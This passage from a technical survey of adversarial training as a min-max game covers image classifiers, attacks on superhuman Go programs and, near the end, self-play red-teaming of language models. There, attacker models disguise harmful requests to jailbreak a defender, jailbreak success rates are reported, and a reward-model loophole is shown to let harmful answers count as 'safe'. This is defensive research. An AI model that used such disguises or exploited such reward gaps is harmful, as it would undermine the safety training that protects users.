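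Adversarial training never uses the equilibrium attack. Its attack formula allows only shifts of −ε, 0 and ε, and a shift of size ε is larger than the equilibrium shift, which gives the defender a reason to use the feature with its sign reversed. Training would move away from the equilibrium classifier even if it started there, because the weights on the non-robust features would be zero. The attack would then leave those features unchanged, and the defender would find them useful again in the next round.

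### Why the classifier is unique

Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two saddle points of this game. By the chain of inequalities behind interchangeability, all four combinations have the same payoff, so in particular

f(x₁, y₁) = f(x₂, y₁).

Both x₁ and x₂ are therefore best responses to y₁. But any attack has only one best response. If there were two, consider their average. The hinge loss is convex in the weights, so the average classifier's expected hinge loss would be no higher than the mean of their losses, and its penalty would be strictly smaller than the mean of their penalties. It would have a lower total than either best response, which is impossible, so x₁ and x₂ must be the same classifier.

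Every equilibrium therefore contains the classifier constructed above, which puts no weight on the non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues also prove separately that this weight must be zero, using a longer argument that compares losses example by example. The attack need not be unique. If an example is so far from the decision boundary that even the worst perturbation leaves its hinge loss at zero, the attacker can choose any allowed perturbation.

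"Robust" here means only that the classifier gives zero weight to the non-robust features. If every feature is non-robust, the equilibrium classifier's weights are all zero and it can't distinguish the classes.

### Substituting the attack before minimising

Because the worst perturbation has a formula, the defender can insert it into the objective before choosing any weights. The problem becomes

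min_x E[max(0, 1 − c Σ x_j z_j + ε Σ |x_j|)] + (λ/2) Σ x_j².

This is the worst-case loss φ(x) = max_y f(x, y), written out in full. Balcan and colleagues call minimising it optimal adversarial training.

The objective now contains the attacker's reply to every possible weight. Suppose an example has positive hinge loss, a feature has mean 0.01, and ε = 0.02. Under a fixed attack computed against a positive weight, the feature adds 0.01x_j to the loss on average, so the defender can lower the loss by making the weight x_j negative. In the substituted objective, the feature instead adds −0.01x_j + 0.02|x_j|, which is 0.01x_j for positive weights and 0.03|x_j| for negative ones, so the minimum is at zero. The same averaging argument as before extends this to all examples, so the minimum gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

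Since the game has a saddle point, a model with the lowest worst-case loss must be part of one, so minimising φ yields the equilibrium classifier. But the formula for the worst attack on that classifier leaves the non-robust features unperturbed, which the equilibrium attack generally does not. The classifier and this attack therefore form a min-max point, but generally not a saddle point.

### The experiments

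Balcan and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data with 2,000 non-robust features of mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, a robust feature that was correct with probability 0.7, and ε = 0.02. They used 10,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 50 rounds. The distance from each example to a linear classifier's decision boundary can be computed exactly, so the robust accuracies they report don't depend on the strength of an attack.

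| | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternating training** | 100% | 0% |
| **Substituted objective** | 70% | 70% |

The weights from alternating training kept fluctuating, and after 50 rounds the positive weights were larger in magnitude than the negative ones. The calculation with weights of 0.03 and −0.01 has the same pattern and shows how a classifier can be perfect on unaltered data but wrong on every attacked example. The classifier trained on the substituted objective reached 70% because it relied on the robust feature, which made it more robust but lowered its standard accuracy by 30 points. Its other weights were small but not exactly zero, which the researchers attribute to stochastic gradient descent.

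The second experiment used MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 8,000 training and 1,500 test images. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so these data don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Each method updated a linear classifier with five gradient steps per round. With ε = 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range, the classifier trained on the substituted objective reached about 80% robust accuracy by round 10, compared with 20% for alternating training. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training.

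At ε = 96/255, the classifier trained with the substituted objective still had about 50% robust accuracy, while the one trained by alternating updates had none. At ε = 128/255, which is enough to turn every image the same grey, neither had any.

### One gradient step per attack

The theorem assumes that both players optimise fully in every round, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not do this. In their MNIST experiments, the results depended heavily on the number of gradient steps per round. When they took one step instead of five, alternating training and the substituted objective gave similar robust accuracy. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 percentage points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. The substituted objective did slightly better with more steps.

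They found the result for a single step surprising, but it follows from the convex version of Danskin's theorem, which Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) had already applied to linear classifiers in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. For this linear classifier, the hinge loss with the attack held fixed has the same gradient as the substituted objective, so the two methods make identical updates from the same weights and data. Their updates first differ at the second step, when alternating training still uses the attack computed for the weights before the first step.

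This also means that nothing in the game itself prevents adversarial training from reaching the equilibrium. The worst-case loss is convex in the weights and has a unique minimum, so subgradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the equilibrium classifier. With constant steps, the non-robust weights would keep jittering around zero, much as x did in the game xy. Standard adversarial training computes a new attack for every weight update, so it resembles subgradient descent on the worst-case loss far more than the setting of the theorem. A method that takes several weight steps against each attack would be closer to that setting.

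Charles and colleagues found a similar contrast for data that a linear classifier can separate. In their version of full refitting, the defender picks any classifier that separates the original examples and all the perturbed ones so far. Unlucky picks can leave some example very close to the boundary for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. If the defender instead takes one gradient step per attack, the number of rounds needed to move the boundary at least the attack budget away from every example grows only polynomially as the budget approaches the largest achievable distance.

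In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), Li, Fang and colleagues studied one-step training with an exponential loss and no penalty on the weights. The weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest example. If the attack budget suits the length of the run, the error in direction after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for training on unaltered data. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps with adversarial training and about 10⁴³ with unaltered data.

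Both papers assume a budget small enough that the classes stay separable after the attack. In Balcan and colleagues' synthetic data, the budget is about twice that limit, so the papers' rates don't apply, but the convexity argument still does.

### Later work on richer models

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that equilibrium theory has covered only toy models with static players, but still connects it to robust overfitting, in which a deep network's robust accuracy on test data falls late in training. The paper attributes this fall to non-robust features that the network memorises after the learning rate drops, much as the linear classifier fits non-robust features in every round. This is only an analogy, since the linear result does not depend on memorising individual examples and holds even with unlimited data.

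*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a neural network on structured data that also contains robust and non-robust features. It proves that under standard training from a random start, the network learns mainly the non-robust features throughout and ends up with a non-robust solution. As its title indicates, it finds that adversarial training can improve robustness, so non-robust features alone do not make adversarial training fail.

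Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, criticise the assumption of independent features, which deep classifiers don't satisfy. They treat the training examples as the players instead. An adversarial example from one class can look to the network like an ordinary example from another. If the two are in different batches, a step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent then cycles.

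The proof relies on a linear approximation, and training can converge even when losses conflict. For example, between −1 and 1, any step that lowers (x − 1)² raises (x + 1)², but gradient descent that alternates between the two still settles at x = 0 if its steps shrink suitably. The remedy in *AT-Field* is to train on each adversarial example together with the unaltered example that most resembles it. On CIFAR-10, compared with the method it builds on, this raised accuracy from 82.25% to 83.07% on unaltered images and from 48.33% to 48.58% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Gains this small are weak evidence that cycling between batches was hindering training.

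## What non-convergence means for the robustness of deep networks

As earlier examples showed, a model can have a low worst-case loss even if training stops at a pair that is not a saddle point. Training can also converge to a useless model. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks on MNIST, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. No attack can change such a network's answers, but about nine in ten are wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure robustness directly instead of checking whether training has converged.

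### Training loss and failed attacks

The training loss is the loss under the attacks used in training. It can't exceed the worst-case loss on the same images, but it can be far lower if those attacks were weak. It is also measured on the training images, and the network may do worse on new ones. The training loss may therefore fall because the network has become more robust, because the attack has stopped working, or because the network has memorised the training images.

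Testing on new images rules out memorisation but not a weak attack. If an attack on an image fails, the loss it reached is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the robust accuracy may be too high. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with different numbers of steps and random starting points, always with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy fell as they searched harder:

| | 1 starting point | 20 starting points |
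|---|---|---|
| **40 steps** | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| **100 steps** | 91.8% | 89.3% |

This can be consistent with their finding that 100,000 runs from random starting points ended at similar losses. With 20 starting points, an image counts as an error if any one run succeeds, and near a decision boundary a slightly higher loss can be enough. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. But the benefit varies. When Wong, Rice and Kolter increased the number of restarts from 1 to 10 on an ImageNet network in *Fast is better than free* (2020), its accuracy only fell from 43.46% to 43.43%.

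*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that accuracy drops only marginally between a 100-step and a 1,000-step attack, and that restarts have little effect. The paper presents this as evidence against gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead to damaging perturbations. The results show that more steps or restarts of the same attack would find little, but a different attack may still find more. Researchers therefore now commonly test with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

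The choice of attack can change which method looks best. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* compares its own training method, ReBAT, with an earlier one called MLCAT. Under a 20-step PGD attack, MLCAT has higher accuracy, at 64.73% to ReBAT's 59.59%. Under AutoAttack, ReBAT is slightly ahead, at 54.78% to 54.65%.

### Transferred attacks

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost less accuracy under attacks computed on an adversarially trained copy than under white-box attacks. It lost almost none under attacks computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images. A seven-step attack of this kind lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0%.

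On MNIST, the strongest white-box attack tested reduced accuracy to 89.3%, but the same attack computed on a copy of the network reduced it only to 95.7%. Strength against one network also doesn't guarantee strength against another. Among attacks computed on a different architecture, the single-step attack transferred slightly better than PGD, leaving 95.4% accuracy compared with 96.4%. The earlier game with two local saddle points is a simple example of this problem, since the worst attack on one model was harmless to the other.

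These figures date from 2017, but newer transferred attacks can also leave accuracy high, as in the 2025 study of transparency described earlier. Transferred attacks are still a realistic test if attackers can't obtain the weights. They can also show that a white-box test is faulty. An attacker who has the model could use the transferred attack too, so if it does more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack must have missed the worst perturbation.

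### Certified bounds

An attack gives an upper limit on a network's accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation, and certification gives a lower limit. A certificate proves that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer on a given image, so the lower limit is the share of test images whose answers are both correct and certified. The proof takes the weights as given, so it holds whether or not training converged.

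For a small ReLU network, a solver can either find an allowed perturbation that changes the network's answer or prove that none exists. The network is linear once every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, and the solver represents these states with variables that are 0 or 1. The number of combinations can double with each additional unit, so the method doesn't scale to large networks.

Wong and colleagues did this for two small MNIST networks, one trained with PGD and one with single-step attacks. Both were trained with ε = 0.3 but tested here with ε = 0.1:

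| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **PGD** | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| **Single step** | 97.53% | 96.8% |

A 50-step attack with 10 restarts missed errors on just under 1% of the images. At ε = 0.3, the perturbation budget used in training, accuracy under PGD was 89.90% and 88.77%. Exact verification would have taken too long at that budget, so nobody knows how many errors the attack missed.

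Faster methods compute a looser bound. Interval bound propagation, for example, bounds the values each unit can take. Suppose a network computes relu(z + 1) − relu(z) and labels an input "positive" if the result exceeds 0.5. For every z between 0 and 1, the result is 1. But the first term ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic can only place the result between 0 and 2. The method fails to certify the label even though no attack within this range of z can change it. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due to a loose bound rather than a vulnerable network.

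In 2020, Wong and colleagues wrote that certified guarantees for larger networks did not match the robustness that adversarial training appeared to achieve. A certificate also covers only perturbations within its stated budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply when the budget was slightly larger than the one used in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step attacks make adversarial training much cheaper, but they can also make it fail completely. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack and 10 restarts:

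| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step of 8/255 from the original image** | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| **One step of 10/255 from a random start** | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| **One step of 16/255 from a random start** | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| **Seven-step PGD** | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

These failures are known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), the drop happens within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) notes that accuracy under the single-step attack rises rapidly at the same time. The failure therefore doesn't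 show up in the training loss.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which a network, at the end of single-step training, was 94.22% accurate under the single-step attack and 0.00% accurate under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The network was 75.43% accurate on unaltered images, so the attack it had trained on improved its accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar overfitting, which they call label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces only a very limited set of patterns, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern.

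*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking. Suppose that, along the gradient direction, the loss rises from 0.1 at the original image to 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, then falls back to 0.1 at the edge. A single full-sized step lands at the edge, where the loss is 0.1, while an attack with smaller steps would find the peak. Training against the single-step attack does nothing to remove that peak. The model may then be close to a best response to the single-step attack, even though other attacks within the budget produce a much higher loss.

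Starting the attack from a random point helps because it produces perturbations of intermediate size. Another option is to test the network regularly with PGD on a few training images and stop training when accuracy collapses. With this method, the network in the table's first row reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD. A penalty that keeps the gradient similar across the whole box also works, but *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* notes that such remedies can take as long as multi-step training.

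The remedies may also fail at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds noise, with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their accuracies were close (22.68% and 23.78%). At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13% and the paper's own single-step method kept 3.46%. Researchers were still comparing remedies in *SORA* (2026).

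### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training also loses robustness, but more slowly. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. The following table gives the highest robust accuracy on test images and the average over the last five epochs. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

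| Data set | Highest | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **SVHN (house numbers)** | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| **ImageNet** | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The network gets better at the min-max problem on the training images but worse on new ones, so running the training closer to convergence can make it less robust.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the best version of the network. With a smaller network than the one in the table, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set to choose the version. Early stopping also changed how they saw newer training methods. TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10.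 Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and type of attack, and TRADES fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2% when the remedy was weight penalties, covering part of each image, or blending pairs of images. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in robust accuracy more gradual but did not prevent it, and they lowered peak accuracy.

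### Balance between the players and rival explanations

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Yifei Wang, Liangchen Li and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to what the network memorises after the learning rate drops. The smaller weight updates let it fit the fine patterns that attacks add to images, which makes the defender too strong for the attacker. Before the drop, the updates are too large for the network to fit these patterns, and robust accuracy stays level. "Balance" here means only that robust accuracy stays level, and either player might still gain by deviating.

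Memorising the patterns could make the network less robust. Suppose an attack adds subtle cat-like features to a training image of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat. The network then learns to classify images with these features as dogs. An attacker can now get a test image of a cat classified as a dog by strengthening its cat features, which is easier than adding features of another class.

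Wang and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Robust overfitting began whenever they reduced the learning rate, and did not occur by the end of training if they never reduced it. They also saved attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. After they reduced the learning rate, the network classified most of these images correctly, but without a reduction it never classified more than a quarter of them correctly.

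The most specific test concerns pairs of classes. The account predicts that if attacks on training images often made the network classify dogs as cats before the reduction, attacks on test images will make it classify more cats as dogs afterwards. The researchers found this correlation. It grew after the reduction and stayed near zero without one, a pattern that a shortage of data alone would not predict.

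The account also explains why overfitting was worst when the attacker's budget in training was about 10/255, and milder when it was smaller or larger. A weak attack adds few patterns to memorise, and a very strong one adds patterns that the network can't memorise even with small updates.

ReBAT reduces the learning rate by a smaller factor and adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to those of an averaged network. The weights of the averaged network are a running average of the weights so far. ReBAT++ also uses a stronger training attack after the reduction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, first at the best point according to a validation set and then at the end of training:

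| Method | Small network: best, end | Larger network: best, end |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard adversarial training** | 47.51%, 42.31% | 51.94%, 45.87% |
| **Weight averaging alone** | 49.89%, 43.83% | 52.65%, 46.34% |
| **AWP** | 50.09%, 49.85% | 53.32%, 53.38% |
| **ReBAT** | 51.13%, 51.22% | 54.78%, 54.80% |
| **ReBAT++** | 51.49%, 51.39% | 54.80%, 54.91% |

Weight averaging alone raises peak robustness but doesn't stop the decline, because the average eventually follows the deteriorating weights. AWP, an earlier method that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, prevents nearly all of the decline. Wang and colleagues interpret AWP as another way of restraining the defender, but other explanations could also account for its success. The experiments on timing and class pairs are therefore better evidence for their account than ReBAT's success.

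Limited data is the main rival explanation. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the highest robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robust accuracy averaged only 52.9% at the end of training, but they attribute this to large fluctuations between epochs, not to a steady decline. Wang and colleagues object to explanations that would apply equally to ordinary training, which hardly overfits on the same images. However, adversarial training has to fit a box around each image instead of a single point, which may require more data. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger data set is harder to memorise.

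Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust overall, but at every width, robust accuracy fell after its peak, so network size doesn't explain the decline.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's objective. The underlying game uses the 0-1 loss, but in training both players normally use the cross-entropy, a continuous loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. After scaling, the cross-entropy is never below the 0-1 loss, so the defender can limit the number of errors on attacked images by minimising it. But an attacker who maximises it only raises the upper limit on errors and may not cause any.

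Suppose there are ten classes and two possible attacks on an image. After attack A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. After attack B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 after A and 0.71 after B, so the attacker chooses A. But the network's answer is still right after A, and only B would have caused an error.

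With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer, and one above log 10 (2.30) guarantees an error. Between these values, the answer may be right or wrong. With two classes, the two thresholds are the same, so maximising the cross-entropy also finds an error whenever one exists. The objection therefore doesn't affect the two-class games in earlier sections.

Robey and colleagues also give an example with an actual classifier, which has three classes and computes the scores −z₂, −z₁ and z₁ from an input (z₁, z₂). The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it by a distance of up to 0.8. The attacker gets the largest cross-entropy, 0.97, by moving it to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier still chooses the correct class. Moving it diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives a cross-entropy of only 0.92, but the third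 class now has the highest score, so the classifier gets it wrong.

"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" proposes that the attacker maximise a margin instead of the cross-entropy. The margin is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The paper's attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation does. But BETA can still miss errors, because the margin in a deep network, like the cross-entropy, is generally not concave in the perturbation, so the search may not find the true maximum.

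In their version of adversarial training, the attacker maximises the margin and the defender minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked images. The game is no longer zero-sum, so the theorem that all saddle points have the same payoff does not apply. Different equilibria could give the defender different losses, and their strategies might not be interchangeable. The change has little effect on training itself, because the defender still chooses weights in anticipation of the attacker's reply, as in the original min-max problem. However, training does need a rule for ties, because with three or more classes the attacker may be indifferent between two attacks that have the same margin but give the defender different cross-entropies.

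BETA did well as a test of existing networks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. But APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, did as well as BETA or slightly better on every network with the same number of steps.

The evidence from training is weaker. The table compares networks trained with ten-step attacks, giving accuracy first with early stopping and then at the end of training:

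| Training method | Under BETA | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 43.64%, 40.21% | 44.36%, 42.62% |
| **With BETA** | 44.54%, 44.36% | 44.32%, 44.12% |

Training with BETA almost eliminated the decline, but with early stopping the two methods were about equally robust. BETA is also much slower, because it runs nine searches for each CIFAR-10 image. Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong objective. However, ReBAT and AWP largely eliminate it too, and ReBAT's attacker still maximises the cross-entropy. The wrong objective may contribute to robust overfitting, but training can largely avoid the problem without correcting the objective.

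### Robustness without an equilibrium

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 entries for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. In a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, on the *Initial Query* page of security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the top network has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images. The record in 2026 is therefore at least about 71%, unless a stronger attack has since lowered that network's figure.

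The top two networks in that copy were trained with 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, one architecture had a robust accuracy of 63.44% with a 2021 method that used generated images, and 67.31% with a 2023 method that used a better image generator. ReBAT, without extra data, reached 54.80% with a network of the same width and slightly greater depth. These gaps are much larger than the gains from ReBAT or BETA over standard training with early stopping, though other differences in training may account for some of the gaps.

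Adversarial training has made networks more robust without anyone having to show that it reached an equilibrium. In 2017, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, and the best networks have since passed 70% under a stronger set of attacks. These gains came despite the failures of Danskin's theorem and the hardness results for stationary pairs. Wong and colleagues conclude that a single-step attack from a random start can be enough for training, but that measuring robustness requires strong attacks.

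Random restarts often end at similar losses, which supports this view. This suggests that gradient attacks during training usually get about as far as gradient methods can, even without finding the worst perturbation. The support is limited, because AutoAttack still finds errors that PGD misses, and the one comparison with exact verification used simple images and a third of the training budget for perturbations.

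The top network in the copied leaderboard still loses about 22 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Non-convergence could be one reason, but robust overfitting suggests that more thorough optimisation on the same images would not close the gap. To attribute the gap to non-convergence, researchers would need to find weights with a lower worst-case loss on the training images and show that these weights also make the network more robust on new images.

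## Adversarial training in Go and in language models

An attack on an image classifier is usually a short search for one damaging perturbation. The attacker of a Go program or a chatbot can instead be a trained model that chooses every move or writes every prompt. Both the attacker and the defender then learn during adversarial training, and researchers can test the finished defender by training a new attacker against it.

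### Superhuman Go programs and weak adversaries

Go has a saddle point in pure strategies under rules that prevent endless play. An optimal player can still lose with the less favourable colour. But if the players alternate colours and draws are impossible, an optimal player wins at least half of its games against any opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, falls far short of this. KataGo combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was running at superhuman settings.

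The adversary is a weak player that amateurs can beat. It wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders, so it is nearly a best response to KataGo without being a good strategy in general. The same attack works against other superhuman programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The adversaries could query the program's network on any position but could not access its weights or gradients.

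KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence themselves. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary.

The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved program.

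The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large patterns. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did not train it against attacks.

The table shows how often adversaries won. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 visits.

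| Defence | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| **Added positions, December 2023** | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| **Added positions, December 2023** | Variant of the original | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Added positions, May 2024** | Variant of the original | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds** | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
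| **Nine rounds** | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds** | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| **Transformer** | Variant of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but it had little success against deeper search. A win rate below one half doesn't prove that a program is suboptimal, since even an optimal player might lose every game with the less favourable colour. However, the researchers found that humans could easily avoid the mistakes behind these losses.

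Cycling does not seem to explain the failure. When Tseng and colleagues matched programs and adversaries from different rounds, each program could generally beat all earlier adversaries if it searched enough, and adversaries could generally beat earlier programs. If training had cycled, old adversaries should have started winning again. Instead, the program learned to resist the attacks it had met but not new variants of them.

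An optimal strategy for Go exists, but neither self-play nor these defences found one. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, although finding attacks already took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds. They also suggest, but did not test, methods that maintain a population of strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium.

### A safety theorem for language models

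*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent or harmless ones to look dangerous, and the defender responds to the rewritten prompts. A reward model scores the result, and the defender scores highest when it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

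Let the payoff f be minus the defender's reward. In the theorem, the payoff is 1 for an unsafe answer, between −1 and 0 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal. The theorem states that if the two policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sends that prompt gets 1, so the equilibrium attacker must also get 1, because it plays a best response. But the defender could lower the payoff to 0 or less by refusing everything, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

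This argument requires that the attacker can send any prompt and that the defender has at least one policy that is safe on every prompt. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the defender to policies that don't refuse harmless requests, and say that the theorem still applies unchanged. But that restriction excludes the policy of refusing everything, so the proof needs a replacement, such as a policy that refuses only harmful requests. A particular network may not be able to represent such a policy.

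The theorem also counts an answer as "safe" whenever the reward model gives it a non-negative score. In training, this score is the sum of one part for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If the reward model misclassifies a disguised harmful request as harmless, a harmful answer is penalized on the first part but rewarded on the second. With equal weights, the total is 0, which meets the theorem's definition of safe.

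### Random answers and unused prompts

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their words at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation.

Suppose there are two prompts, A and B. The defender's best response to A is to refuse, which gives the attacker a payoff of 0. On B, a helpful answer gives the attacker −1 and a harmful one gives 1. Now suppose the attacker always sends A, and the defender refuses A but would answer B helpfully or harmfully with equal probability. The attacker can't gain by switching to B, since its expected payoff is 0 on either prompt. The defender is already responding to A as well as it can, and changing its response to B would make no difference because the attacker never sends B. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium,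 even though the defender would answer B harmfully half the time.

Wen and colleagues therefore require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal, then an unsafe answer is never a best response, so the defender never gives one. This conclusion is stronger, but it holds for any defender that answers every prompt optimally, whatever the attacker does. The theorem leaves open how training against an attacker could produce such a defender.

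If prompts and answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of each, so an equilibrium exists when the players may use any policies. As in Go, proving this is easier than showing that training a neural network reaches the equilibrium, which neither theorem does.

### How close training came

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence. As evidence that training approaches a safe defender, they report that the defender's harmlessness rate settled near 100% against the attacker it trained with. But an equilibrium also requires that no other attacker do better against that defender. Image classifiers trained on single-step attacks learned to resist those attacks but remained vulnerable to others.

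Their safety tests show that the defender had not reached the theorem's equilibrium. Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attacks on chatbots, from 86.4% to 48.9%. At the equilibrium, it would be zero by the reward model's standard. PAIR and AutoDAN, two methods that adapt their prompts to the defender, still succeeded 18.5% and 33.6% of the time after training, down from 30.5% and 55.5%. These are substantial improvements, and the model answered nearly as many of WildJailbreak's harmless requests as before.

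Wen and colleagues train separate models for the two roles, freezing one while they update the other. They argue that when one model plays both roles, the opposing objectives interfere. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. They judged this comparison with the reward model from their own training, which may favour their method. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, the automated attack AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 54.69% of the time, down from 75.00%.

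They also say that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. Their evidence is a comparison, on 320 harmful requests, of attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. This isn't enough, because later defenders in the Go experiments also resisted earlier attackers, yet a newly trained adversary could still beat them. A stricter test would freeze the final language model and train new attackers against it from several starting points.

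### Objectives that are not exact opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's objective should not be the exact opposite of the defender's. In a zero-sum game, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender might then learn little about real attacks.

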